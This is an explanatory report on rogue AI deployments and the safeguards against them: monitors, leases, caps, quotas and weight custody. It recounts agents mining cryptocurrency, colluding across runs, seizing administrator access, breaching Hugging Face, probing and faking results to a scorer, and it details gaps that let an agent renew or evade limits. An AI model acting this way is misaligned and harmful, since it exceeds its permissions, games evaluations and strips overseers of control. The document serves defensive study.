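### What makes a deployment rogue

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, named this danger "rogue deployment" in *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*. A rogue deployment is a deployment of a model without the developer's safety measures, meaning those the developer applies to every use of the model, including use by its own staff. One such measure is trusted monitoring, in which a weaker model that the developer trusts checks the stronger model's work.

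In a rogue internal deployment, a model runs in the developer's own data centre without the safety measures, whereas in a rogue external deployment, the weights leave the data centre and run on hardware the developer doesn't control. An agent could start an internal deployment in the course of its work, and so could a person. Hackers who broke in but couldn't get the weights out could run the model there and use it remotely. Employees could run it for personal gain, and senior leaders could use it against rivals inside or outside the company. Somebody might also skip a safety step out of laziness.

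A rogue deployment is therefore not quite the same thing as an unauthorised run:

| | Safety measures in place | Safety measures absent |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody with authority started or permitted the run | Ordinary use | An executive runs the model with its monitor switched off |
| Nobody with authority did | An agent stores a job that nobody wanted, which calls the model through the usual monitored service | An agent starts a copy of its model that no monitor reads |

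### Few actions to start, many to do serious harm

Shlegeris worries about rogue deployments mainly because starting one is much easier than causing a catastrophe. Gaining enough money, weapons or influence to threaten the world is very hard for people. An AI that isn't far smarter than people would need many actions to do it, and each would give safety measures another chance to detect it. But an agent with direct access to the weights might need only about twenty lines of simple code to start an unmonitored copy, which could then take all the other actions.

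Suppose a monitor has a 1% chance of catching each suspicious action, independently of the others. An AI that needs 1,000 such actions would complete them all unnoticed about once in 23,000 attempts, while an AI that needs only 20 to start an unmonitored copy would go unnoticed 82% of the time. To make the second AI as unlikely to succeed as the first, the monitor would need about a 40% chance of catching each action.

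The assumption of independence overstates the monitor's reliability, since a monitor that misses a certain kind of action may miss it every time. Shlegeris considers a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to ignore its training) that makes the monitor approve everything. He also mentions a possible exception to his claim about the number of actions. An AI might need only a few actions to sabotage its successor's training without any rogue deployment, for example by tampering with the data.

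A rogue deployment can start small. Ten processors for one hour might be enough for thousands of unrestricted actions, which the AI could use to look for a way to run for longer.

### Harder to prevent, easier to shut down

Shlegeris suspects that internal rogue deployments may be a bigger problem than theft of the weights, because developers can defend against theft fairly simply by limiting how much data leaves the data centre. If a model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and the data centre allows 10 gigabytes of unapproved uploads a day, stealing them would take 100 days. This limit does not stop an internal rogue deployment, which can run without uploading the weights anywhere outside.

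An internal copy is easier to shut down than one running elsewhere. The developer knows where its data centre is and can switch off the whole site, so the argument that control over running gives developers leverage is strongest here. Shlegeris calls this option reliable but expensive. If a developer suspects that one bad copy is running somewhere on 100,000 processors but can't find it, the developer must either stop every customer's service or let the copy run during the search. The developer also has limited time to use this advantage, because a copy that keeps running may find a way out.

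### Why research agents have the access

An agent that does AI research may have to train models, test them and rewrite the software that runs them. The developer therefore gives it processors, permission to start jobs and perhaps the models' weights, which an agent that answers customers' emails never handles. Because starting model runs is part of the research agent's job, an unauthorised run can look like another experiment. If the agent has approval for 100 processor-hours of training and uses 10 of them to run a copy of its own model, a record that shows only the total will still match the approval.

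A developer could instead keep the weights out of reach and make the agent request every model run through a service that adds monitoring. Shlegeris thinks the size of the problem depends on whether agents can do their work this way, and that it is probably serious if they do a lot of research with direct access to the weights. He is unsure how much of a burden it would be to monitor all internal use carefully enough. Some research requires direct access, such as work on how a model's weights produce its behaviour, and every extra check slows down the people and agents who have to pass it. These delays will affect developers more if they hand more of their research to agents.

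### ROME and the cryptocurrency

ROME, which mined cryptocurrency during its training, is a coding agent from a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes training ROME by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. ROME attempted programming tasks in sandboxes, with rules on which outside addresses each sandbox could reach.

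Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from servers used to train an AI agent. Some looked like attempts to reach parts of the internal network, and others looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing calculations. The team training the agent first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured network rule or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. When the team compared the alert times with its training records, it found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was executing code. The logs of those episodes showed that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic.

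The team concluded that the agent had diverted processors from training to mining. It had also opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, of a kind that can let an outsider get past a firewall. Neither action was requested in the task instructions or needed to complete the tasks.

The evidence that the traffic came from the agent's own sessions is fairly good. The timing alone would be weak evidence, because a training server spends much of its time running episodes in which an agent executes code. The logs are stronger evidence, but the team's account of the incident doesn't reproduce any. It also omits the number of episodes, the amount mined and the owner of the wallet that received the money.

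The wallet would help show whether the agent chose to mine or ran an infected package. The team built its programming tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories, and public code sometimes contains hidden malicious programs. An agent that ran an infected package would have started the steps that led to mining without choosing to mine, and the money would have gone to whoever wrote the package. The team knew about this risk, since it later planted malicious files and vulnerable packages in its own safety tests. It describes the behaviour as spontaneous and may have seen logs that rule out an infection, but nobody else can check whether an infection was the cause.

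*Let It Flow* calls the incidents "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning. The phrase resembles Omohundro's argument that agents will seek resources to achieve almost any goal, but it's hard to see what goal the mining served. Cryptocurrency wouldn't have helped ROME fix a bug, and the mining took processors away from training. The agent may simply have imitated mining scripts in its training data. It is reasonable to believe that the agent's actions caused the mining, but much less reasonable to believe that it wanted the money.

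On the published evidence, ROME used compute without permission during runs that the team's own training system had started, so it wasn't a rogue deployment. The team reports diverted processors but no copies of the model running on them. Mining software is ordinary code with no model in it.

The case is also less reassuring about detection than it looks. Miners normally have to communicate with the outside world to get paid, which gave the firewall traffic to detect. A copy of a model running inside the data centre might send nothing out.

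### What OpenAI's agents gained in July 2026

The other case was much larger. In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to test how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. METR, whose staff investigated with Redwood Research's chief scientist, reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Each was supposed to work alone, without internet access. About 95% of the agents involved in what followed ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

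Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's August technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents that got stuck started looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a service that supplied them all with software. About 1,200 agents joined in, and 700 of them attacked the company Hugging Face.

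The agents' access grew over about two months:

| Date | What agents had gained |
|---|---|
| May | A way to exchange messages, and internet access, during training runs |
| 26 June | Administrator access to the software service |
| 8 July | Messages and internet access again, after OpenAI had rebuilt the service |
| 11–13 July | The ability to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers, administrator-level access to one of its clusters, and copies of four private code repositories |
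| 19 July | Administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, and 956 stored secrets such as passwords and keys |

OpenAI treats the events of 19 July as separate from the attack on Hugging Face. They apparently involved a different unreleased model, whose agents found credentials and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the message board as a way for agents to pool work and computing power across separate runs. Each agent had a budget that limited how long it could work. The agent that founded the main board had already done a lot of research by the time a second agent arrived, about ten hours later, with the same task and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the second agent then handed out work to hundreds of others. Because each budget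 limited only one run, the project could continue as long as any participating agent had budget left, without any agent having to start a new run.

Some agents also left small programs that would start when OpenAI's scoring software checked their answers, after the agents' own runs had ended. These programs, which like ROME's mining needed no model, sent information about the scorer back to the board. METR counted 351 messages that might have come from such programs but expects that most were false alarms, often caused by agents setting off their own programs. At least one message was real and revealed part of the command that started the scorer.

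The agents showed surprisingly little attachment to their own runs. Many volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash them or make them fail their tasks, because the results would help the others. One agent hesitated to give up a very large remaining budget, then agreed because it thought its own chance of passing was already close to zero. This fits the view that agents value running only as a means to something else, since agents that valued it for its own sake would have been much less willing to take part.

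The agents were mostly trying to pass the test. METR's AI analysis of a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour found that 97 were interested in learning about the scorer or getting access to it. The agents could already produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check transcripts, so breaking into another company was unnecessary.

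### Whether the agents started any model runs

OpenAI had launched these agents itself. On 20 July its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and shut down six pods (groups of programs that a cluster runs together). But neither OpenAI nor METR describes an agent starting another run of a model.

METR didn't report any unauthorised model runs, but that is weak evidence that none happened. Its investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, and starting model runs wasn't one of them. The period they examined also ended on 13 July, six days before agents gained control of the research cluster. OpenAI's report doesn't mention any such runs either, and this is stronger evidence because the report covers 19 July and lists quite minor things that agents created that day. However, it doesn't mention a search for unauthorised model runs.

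It is also unclear whether the agents could have started any. The cluster supported the virtual machines that run agents' commands. An agent that controlled the cluster could start ordinary programs, but to run a model it would also have needed the weights and suitable processors, or a credential for a service that had them. OpenAI doesn't say whether the cluster or any of the 956 secrets gave access to these.

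### How well the incident fits the definition

OpenAI started the runs, so they were developer-initiated, no matter how far the agents strayed from their tasks. Whether this was a rogue deployment depends on which safety measures count.

OpenAI had left out several of its usual safeguards. It ran the tests without the filters that block dangerous requests about hacking, to measure the models' full ability. The monitors that read its models' reasoning covered most of its internal coding agents but not these tests. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could drop more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions.

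On a literal reading of the definition, the tests might count as a rogue deployment from the start. That reading seems too broad, because it would cover every test that a developer deliberately runs without its customer-facing filters. Shlegeris's safety measures apply to all of a model's deployments, and OpenAI never meant these filters to apply to the tests. It relied instead on the sandbox and the limits on network access.

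The agents did get past those, but their models kept running on OpenAI's servers, in OpenAI's harness, which recorded what they thought and did. The records were imperfect because agents had faked the results of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined. All the fakes METR found were small tests, though, and were meant to fool the scorer rather than people. So this looks like an authorised deployment whose safety measures failed, not a rogue one. It did bring the agents closer to a position from which they might have started a rogue deployment.

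A single sentence about OpenAI's models may describe a better candidate. It reports that in some earlier tests, monitoring systems "had been disconnected". *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, infers that models disconnected the monitors, perhaps their own, and so created a rogue internal deployment. A model that switched off its own monitor and carried on working would fit the definition very well. But the sentence does not make clear who disconnected the monitors, and the post asks OpenAI for more details.

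The incident also tested the idea that internal deployments are easy to shut down. On 19 July, OpenAI received a security alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read the 956 secrets and created another administrator account. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down everything using the research model's family. Six days later, it found and shut down one more version, which had been handling little traffic. OpenAI could stop all of these runs, as Shlegeris would expect, but it took ten days to find them all. These models were running openly on its machines, and a copy that an agent had deliberately hidden would presumably be harder to find.

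### The case for overseeing internal use

Shlegeris's argument about numbers of actions takes for granted that somebody will respond when a safety measure catches something. The agents at OpenAI took an enormous number of actions, and people noticed several of them:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the software service as a message board, and the people on call advised that they didn't need to stop the test.
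- **5 July.** After agents' heavy use had crashed the service, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They fixed the weakness and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders handling the incident didn't know how significant the messages between agents were.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The company accepts that some of them should have led to an earlier response. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved that monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so it may work less well on a different one. An earlier alert also might not have changed much, since the staff who got one in June let the test continue.

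The main reason to involve somebody outside the company is that the people who decide whether to stop an internal test usually also want its results. Rules that apply when a company releases a model would not have helped, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, and only a small number of its staff used it. Outside oversight would matter even more if a company's own leaders were running a model without its safety measures.

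Linch, in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, proposes independent or semi-independent auditors for all internal deployments, compulsory logs for untested models, and compulsory reports of incidents as serious as this one. Linch thinks the discovery of the incident was partly luck, because Hugging Face went public first. That is probably too strong, since OpenAI's own alert on 19 July prompted its investigation, and its staff then found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had saved. But OpenAI might not have told the public if Hugging Face hadn't done so five days earlier.

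Logs alone would have made little difference here. OpenAI had detailed records of what the agents did, but nobody read enough of them in time.

Auditors might have read the transcripts, though METR's investigation shows how hard that is. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. In six days at OpenAI, the investigators used about $400,000 worth of model calls, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the material. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled the investigators. Auditors who watched all of a company's internal AI use would have to trust AI at least as much.

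METR also worked on OpenAI's terms. OpenAI chose the period, agreed the seven questions and could remove anything that wasn't public. The period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the data came from 7 July or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only that later period as the scope. The investigators couldn't examine OpenAI's safeguards or the events of 19 July. Unlike auditors with a legal right of access, METR depended on an invitation. It says it was conscious of the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its decisions about the report, though it stands by its conclusions.

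Companies have reasonable objections to giving outsiders that much access. Each auditor who can see an unreleased model's transcripts could leak them or have an account stolen. A duty to report incidents could also tempt a company to look for them less carefully, because it would only have to report the ones it found.

Even so, incident reporting seems the easiest of the three proposals to defend, because it puts little burden on the company and doesn't give outsiders standing access to its systems. By 5 July OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over one of its internal services. If OpenAI had been required to report this promptly, a regulator might have asked, before the tests resumed two days later, what else the agents had been doing there. The first break-in at Hugging Face happened on 11 July.

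## Limits on starting a run

OpenAI needed ten days in July 2026 to find and shut down every version of its research model. Blocking a run before it starts avoids that kind of search and prevents the run from sending emails or spending money. Most agent programs now have several limits that do this, but each has gaps.

### Where the scheduler sits

An agent that keeps its own schedule can change it, so it matters whether the scheduler is part of the agent or separate from it. In *The AI Codebase Maturity Model*, Anderson (2026) describes trying both. Anderson used coding agents to build and maintain an open-source dashboard for managing groups of computers. By April 2026, a system called Hive ran the agents around the clock.

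Hive supports two designs. In self-scheduling, the agent registers its own recurring job, and the supervisor only keeps the agent's session alive. In the supervisor-driven design, the agent reads its instructions, waits for something outside it to send work, and goes back to waiting when the work is done. Every five minutes, the operating system's timer starts a program called the governor, which counts the open bug reports and proposed code changes and sets how often to wake each agent.

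Anderson now uses the supervisor-driven design for every agent, for reliability rather than safety. Under self-scheduling, loops silently stopped firing, permission prompts stalled sessions overnight, and rate limits killed sessions, which nothing restarted. Anderson would wake up to find all the agents had been idle for hours.

The change has safety benefits anyway. An agent that never schedules anything doesn't need a scheduling tool, so the operator can remove the tool. The operator can also prevent all later runs by stopping one timer. But Hive restarts agents that crash and replaces those that stall, so if somebody kills an agent without stopping the supervisor, Hive will soon restart it. Hive stops trying and alerts a person only after a set number of failed restarts.

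An agent can also influence an outside scheduler by changing what the scheduler measures. Hive's scanner agent runs every 30 minutes when the queue holds two items or fewer, and every 10 minutes when it holds more than 20. An agent that filed about twenty needless bug reports could therefore triple the scanner's runs, from 48 to 144 a day, without editing its schedule. The governor also rereads its settings from a file each time, so an agent that could write to that file could change how often it runs.

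Anderson reports neither problem, nor any production incidents from the automated fixes. But Hive had been running on one project for about a week, which Anderson accepts is too short to judge its long-term behaviour.

### Approval of new jobs

An approval step checks that a person has agreed to a job before it becomes active. In Hermes, Nous Research's assistant program with the 60-second scheduler, a job can start paused, with no next run time until somebody resumes it. The program saves the job and the pause together, so the job can't run before the pause takes effect. However, Nous Research also provides a tool that lets the model resume jobs, so an agent with that tool could create a paused job and then approve it itself.

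Approval limits an agent only if the agent can't act without it. GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, lets people review some of the changes that agents propose to bug reports, but calls these approvals "a workflow convenience, not a security control" (GitHub, 2026). An agent with permission to change a bug report can make the change directly instead of proposing it for review.

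GitHub has a firmer check on its Copilot coding agent. When Copilot proposes a code change, the automated workflows that test it don't run until a person approves them, because they may have access to passwords and other secrets. According to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), administrators have been able to turn this check off since March, because waiting for a person slows the work.

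Approving a job is also different from approving what it does on each run. Kiro's *Cron & scheduling* describes an assistant that creates a job when a user types something like "every weekday at 9, summarize my open work". If the user lets the assistant approve everything in a chat session, that permission doesn't carry over to scheduled runs. Kiro considers automatic approval riskier when it recurs than when it lasts for one session. But a separate global override does apply to scheduled runs, so a user who turns it on and forgets to turn it off also removes the approval prompts from those runs.

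### Expiry dates

An expiry date stops a scheduled job that someone approved and then forgot. In Claude Code, a recurring task that belongs to a session runs one last time seven days after its creation and then deletes itself, which Anthropic says limits how long a forgotten loop can run. A session can hold up to 50 scheduled tasks, and an operator can turn the scheduler off. Qoder, which makes another coding agent, sets the same limits of 50 tasks and seven days.

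Without the expiry date, the cap of 50 tasks would do little to limit the total number of runs. Fifty hourly tasks could produce 1,200 runs a day for as long as the session lasted, but with the expiry date they produce about 8,400 in total.

An expiry date doesn't reliably limit a job if something other than a person can renew it. Anthropic advises users who need a task for longer to cancel it and create it again. The model has tools for both steps, so it could renew its own task. A timer in Hive kills and restarts its agents' sessions every six days because, according to Anderson, Claude Code's recurring tasks expire after seven. This is a sensible way to keep a service running, but the renewal requires no human decision, so the seven-day limit wouldn't stop Hive if Anderson forgot about it.

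For longer jobs, Anthropic also suggests using its cloud or desktop tasks, which don't depend on a session. The expiry date therefore applies to the tasks that need it least, since a session's tasks normally stop when the user closes the terminal. A cloud task is easier to forget because it continues with the computer off.

Renewal can also happen by accident. GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents on a code repository, lets an author set a deadline after which a workflow will no longer start. According to GitHub's *Triggers*, recompiling the workflow (converting the author's description into the file that GitHub runs) resets a deadline such as "seven days from now". An author who corrected a typo and recompiled on day six would have given the workflow another week. According to GitHub's newer documentation, recompiling leaves the deadline unchanged unless the author adds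 a special option.

Kiro's scheduled jobs have no expiry date by default and run until somebody pauses or removes them. They can pause automatically after several failures in a row, but a job that keeps succeeding will continue to run even when nobody wants it any more.

### Caps on subagents

A cap on subagents checks a count when an agent tries to start one. Claude Code has two such caps. At the depth limit, the harness removes the tool for starting subagents, so most subagents at that depth can't make the request. When 20 subagents are already running, the model can still try to start another, but the attempt returns an error with an instruction not to retry.

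The right limits are evidently hard to choose. Claude Code first let subagents start their own subagents in June 2026, with a cap of five levels that Anthropic (2026) said would prevent runaway trees. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026) reports that in July Claude Code turned nesting off by default and added the cap of 20. The default is now three layers. OpenAI's Codex was stricter in May, allowing one layer and six open agent threads by default.

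Caps limit only what they count. Anthropic exempts sessions in a mode called ultracode from the limit of 20. A subagent that can use the command line may also be able to start a new Claude Code session, where the counts begin at zero. Operators can also change the caps in a settings file, so an agent that could edit that file could raise them for later sessions.

A cap's effect also depends on whether it covers the whole tree or each agent separately. One version of OpenClaw's documentation describes the default limit of eight running subagents as global, while another describes it as a separate allowance for each agent that starts subagents. Under the second description, the limit would have almost no effect, because an agent can have only five active children. All 3,905 subagents in a full tree could run at once.

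In GitHub's Agentic Workflows, each run can by default assign only one task to another agent and start only one other workflow, according to GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*. GitHub intends these limits to keep the number of runs growing linearly instead of exponentially.

But linear growth can still go on forever. If every run starts exactly one successor and takes 20 minutes, GitHub's default time limit for an agent, the chain produces 72 runs a day. A deadline or a limit on the chain's length would end it.

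### Rules against self-triggering

AWS Lambda limits the length of a chain of runs in which each run starts the next. Lambda is an Amazon service that runs a small program, called a function, whenever a certain event occurs, such as a message arriving in a queue. If the function writes its result to the same queue, the result starts the function again. These functions are ordinary programs, but an agent that answers every email, including its own, could get into the same kind of loop.

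AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* explains how the service catches this:

1. A message starts the function, and AWS attaches a tag to the event.
2. When the function writes a new message, AWS's software passes the tag on with an updated count of how many times the chain has started the function.
3. After about 16 starts, Lambda blocks the next one and notifies the account's owner.

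The feature is on by default, and AWS (2026) extended it to all its commercial regions in August.

The count works only if every step of the loop passes the tag on. Lambda can't detect a loop if it passes through DynamoDB, one of Amazon's database services, or if the function uses an old version of AWS's software. An operator can also switch detection off for a function. When Lambda does stop a loop, the email may take up to three and a half hours to arrive.

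A timer bypasses both the count and a cap on depth because it begins a new chain each time it fires. Branching also weakens the limit, because the tag appears to travel with each message separately. If so, a function that wrote two messages every time it ran could run 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^15 = 65,535 times before all its branches reached the limit.

GitHub Actions runs stored workflows in response to events in a code repository. It limits new runs by checking who caused the event, rather than by counting runs. Each run gets a temporary credential, called a token. According to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, most events that a workflow causes with this token don't start another run. A workflow can still start another by explicitly requesting it. If a workflow opens or updates a proposed code change, GitHub holds the resulting runs until a person with write access approves them.

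This rule blocks a loop at its first step, whereas Lambda allows about 16. But whether the rule applies depends entirely on which credential the workflow uses. With a personal access token, one workflow can start another freely, and the approval step no longer applies. GitHub suggests using such a token to people who want their workflows to trigger each other, so a repository where agents need to do that may already have one.

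In *Agents of Chaos*, two agents named Ash and Flux answered each other for nine days. A rule that made each agent ignore its own messages wouldn't have stopped them, because each was answering the other. A limit of 16 replies, tracked by a count attached to the messages, would have ended the exchange.

### How a lease works

A job can pass all these checks and continue long after anybody wants it. A lease prevents this by ending the job's permission to run at a fixed time unless a person renews it.

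Suppose a lease lasts *L* hours and only a person can renew it. If *L* is 24 and the shopkeeper last renewed her agent's lease at 9 a.m. on Monday, the agent cannot start a run after 9 a.m. on Tuesday. Whenever she forgets about the agent, it can start new runs for at most another 24 hours.

If the software checks the lease only at the start of a run, a run that starts at 8.59 on Tuesday may still be going at 9. If a run can last at most *D* hours, everything ends within *L* + *D* hours. With a 20-minute time limit on each run, the shopkeeper's agent would stop by 9.20. GitHub's deadlines for Agentic Workflows also block new runs but let existing ones finish. To keep strictly to *L*, the software would have to interrupt runs in progress or check the lease before every call to the model.

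The bound also requires subagents to share their parent's end time. If each subagent gets a fresh lease of *L* hours, one that starts in the last minute of its parent's lease can run for almost another *L* hours and start a child just before it ends. A chain of ten generations could then last almost 10*L* hours, or almost ten days in the shopkeeper's case, without anyone renewing a lease.

An agent with access to whatever the person uses to renew the lease can renew it itself. Renewal might require only a password saved in a shared folder, or a link sent to an inbox that the agent reads. Always-on assistants are especially likely to have this access because their owners give them email and browsers. The person should therefore confirm the renewal somewhere the agent can't access, such as on a separate device with its own login.

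If the harness checks the lease, an agent can also avoid the check by copying its files to another machine and running there under a harness without it. A developer can prevent this by checking leases on its own servers before answering each model call, unless the weights are copied too or the agent can switch to another company's model.

Finally, the lease covers only what needs permission to continue, so background scripts like Ash's and rented cloud machines would keep running.

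GitHub's temporary token somewhat resembles a lease. A job on a customer-supplied machine may run for five days, but the token can be refreshed for only 24 hours. Refreshing it doesn't require a person's decision, though, and GitHub advises customers with longer jobs to use a personal access token or another credential.

### What renewals cost

A shorter lease stops a forgotten agent sooner but needs more renewals. For an agent that runs every 30 minutes:

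| Length of lease | Most runs after the last renewal | Renewals a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 | 8,760 |
| 1 day | 48 | 365 |
| 1 week | 336 | 52 |

These figures are for one job. Somebody with 20 jobs on separate one-day leases would have to renew 7,300 times a year.

The lease also stops jobs that people still want. Anderson's complaint about self-scheduling was that the agents sat idle all night, and a one-hour lease would cause this every night. Making the lease longer than the renewal interval reduces the problem. If the shopkeeper renews a 36-hour lease every morning, she can be up to 12 hours late before her agent stops, and a forgotten agent still stops within a day and a half. Letting the current run finish when the lease expires also avoids leaving an order half placed.

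People who get frequent approval requests may approve them without reading them. Anderson's project merged an average of 81 proposed code changes a day in April, and spending five minutes on each would take nearly seven hours. Anderson decided that people's availability was the bottleneck and let the agents merge most changes themselves, with human review only in high-risk areas. Those approvals were for finished code, not for starting runs, but someone asked to approve dozens of runs a day would be under the same pressure. GitHub's review system for bug reports saves time by holding back only low-confidence changes, so a mistaken change rated high-confidence goes through.

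A renewal requirement stops a forgotten agent once its owner stops renewing it, even if she never read what she was approving. Reading matters more when the problem is a job she never wanted. The shopkeeper took two months to discover such a job, which ran every hour. With one-week leases, it would have come up for renewal within a week of its creation, but she would probably have kept it going by pressing a "renew all" button. If she had to renew each job separately, it would have stopped unless she chose to keep it.

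## Limits on money, machines and access

Leases and approvals decide whether a run may start. Once it has started, an agent can do only as much as its money, machines and credentials allow, and only until somebody stops it. Each limit at this stage blocks some routes to compute and leaves others open:

| Limit | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud quota | Renting many machines on one account | Renting on a second account, or running up charges that the quota doesn't count |
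| Spending cap | Long or expensive rentals | Machines that somebody has already paid for |
| Short-lived credential | Using a leaked or forgotten key months later | Anything the agent does before the key expires |
| Network limits | Reaching cloud companies and other people's computers | Machines inside the same network |
| Separate custody of weights | Starting a copy of the model outside the monitored service | Running a different model |
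| Register of running jobs | Running unnoticed as a separate job | Hiding work inside a listed job |
| Shutdown | Every run it reaches | Runs nobody knows about, and copies on machines the developer doesn't control |

### Billing alerts, hard caps and quotas

A billing alert tells a person that spending has passed a certain amount. A hard cap makes the provider refuse to supply anything more. With an alert, spending continues while the billing data catches up:

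overspend = hourly cost × reporting delay

The DN42 bill, at its original size, averaged about $272 an hour. An account spending at that rate would reach $500 in under two hours, and a hard cap set at $500 would stop the bill there. If the owner has set only an alert at $500 and the billing data runs eight hours late, the account will spend almost $2,200 more before the alert goes out. If the owner is asleep and reads the alert seven hours later, the account will spend another $1,900.

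The big cloud providers have long offered spending alerts more readily than spending caps. An operator can set AWS's budgeting tool to stop certain machines automatically, but the tool relies on billing data that typically refreshes every 8 to 12 hours. Google Cloud's budgets only send alerts, though an operator can write a program that disconnects a project from its billing account when an alert arrives. Microsoft's Azure has a true spending limit, but only for free and other credit-based subscriptions. Providers have a decent reason to be cautious, since a hard cap could take a shop's website down on its busiest day.

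A quota limits how many machines an account can run at once. The provider checks it when the request arrives, so the limit applies without delay. It caps the hourly cost but not the total, so it is useful alongside an alert. Five machines at about $54 an hour each cost about $272 an hour, so a quota of one machine would cut the eight-hour overspend from $2,200 to about $435.

A quota on machines limits spending only if the machines cause the cost. The DN42 bill probably came mostly from outgoing data, and one machine can send a great deal of it. Programs can also request a higher quota, so an operator who relies on one should deny them permission to do so.

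### Credentials that expire

In July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed in a public dataset. If those credentials had expired after an hour, they would almost certainly have been useless by the time the agent found them. AWS can issue temporary keys that last between 15 minutes and 12 hours, and many other services offer something similar.

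Making credentials expire doesn't help much if the agent can get a new one whenever the old one runs out. A rented machine often has its own identity, and any program on it can use that identity to get new keys for as long as the machine runs. An agent that obtains the key a service uses to sign its credentials can make more of them. OpenAI reports that its agents were able to do this on 19 July, so they didn't need to preserve their existing access. The remedy is to replace the signing key.

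Many of OpenAI's research jobs used the same credential for the service that supplied their software, so the company couldn't withdraw it from one misbehaving agent without cutting off the rest. On 5 and 6 July it removed the shared credential from new jobs, but by 8 July agents were back on the internet by another route.

### Network limits and indirect routes

An agent with no route to the internet can't rent a machine, break into one elsewhere or download an open-weight model. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct route in July, but they could reach the software service, which could reach the internet. The effectiveness of a network limit therefore depends on the limits on every service the agent can reach.

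OpenAI's new rules are meant to cover these indirect routes. High-risk jobs may reach the web only through a service that holds stored copies of pages. Traffic can get out only if separate controls on the sandbox and the surrounding cluster both fail. Jobs also can't change their own network boundaries. That rule is clearly a response to 19 July, when agents created entry points that may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet.

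These limits hinder ordinary research, because an agent that can't fetch a new software package may be unable to finish a harmless task. OpenAI lets some lower-risk jobs fetch live pages, case by case. None of these rules would stop a rogue internal deployment.

### Keeping the weights apart

Under separate custody, agents can call the model through a monitored service but can't read its weights. An agent that takes over a cluster of processors therefore has no copy of the model to run on them.

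After the July incident, OpenAI moved the research model's checkpoints (versions of the weights saved during training) into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began rekeying the checkpoints. Researchers had evidently been keeping copies in several places, which is convenient for experiments but makes it hard to control who has the weights.

Blocking access to the weights prevents new runs of the model, but a server that has already loaded them into memory can keep running it. The agent could also run another model. An AI company is likely to have open-weight models on its network for comparison, and OpenAI describes no restriction on those.

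### Why shutdown depends on a register

A register lists every running job, with its model, its machines, the person who authorised it and the time it should end. Without one, operators ordered to shut a model down must first find every copy. If 5,001 copies are running and the register lists 5,000, stopping every listed copy shuts down 99.98% of them, but the shutdown still fails if the remaining copy is the dangerous one.

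On 23 July, OpenAI thought it had shut down the research model's whole family. Two days later, it stopped all training and inference related to that model and to models derived from it. On 29 July, staff found a low-traffic version that had survived both shutdowns, with no sign that it had been hiding.

Comparing the register with an independent measurement can reveal unlisted runs. Suppose the listed jobs should keep 9,200 processors busy, but the estimate from power meters is 9,450. Someone then has to account for the other 250. The measurement has to come from equipment that agents can't alter, and it will miss a copy of an agent that runs inside an approved job and uses that job's processors.

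A developer can instead stop everything and restore only the jobs that somebody has checked. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a partial version. Right after the incident, the company paused its frontier models in research clusters for all runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the jobs one at a time. This approach can stop a run that nobody listed, but only if the machines or the network enforce the pause, because a job may not carry out an instruction to pause itself.

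The version found on 29 July may have had no such tools, in which case the pause didn't cover it. A developer can only be sure of stopping a run it can't find by cutting power to the whole site, and that doesn't stop copies elsewhere.

In August, OpenAI was still developing software to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of job, agent or task. The software would make a shutdown much faster, but it depends on the evaluations having complete labels.

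### Whether OpenAI's new safeguards work

OpenAI's other main change was to require automated monitoring of the model's reasoning in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its newer Astra models, the rule covers every run with tools. OpenAI says monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored.

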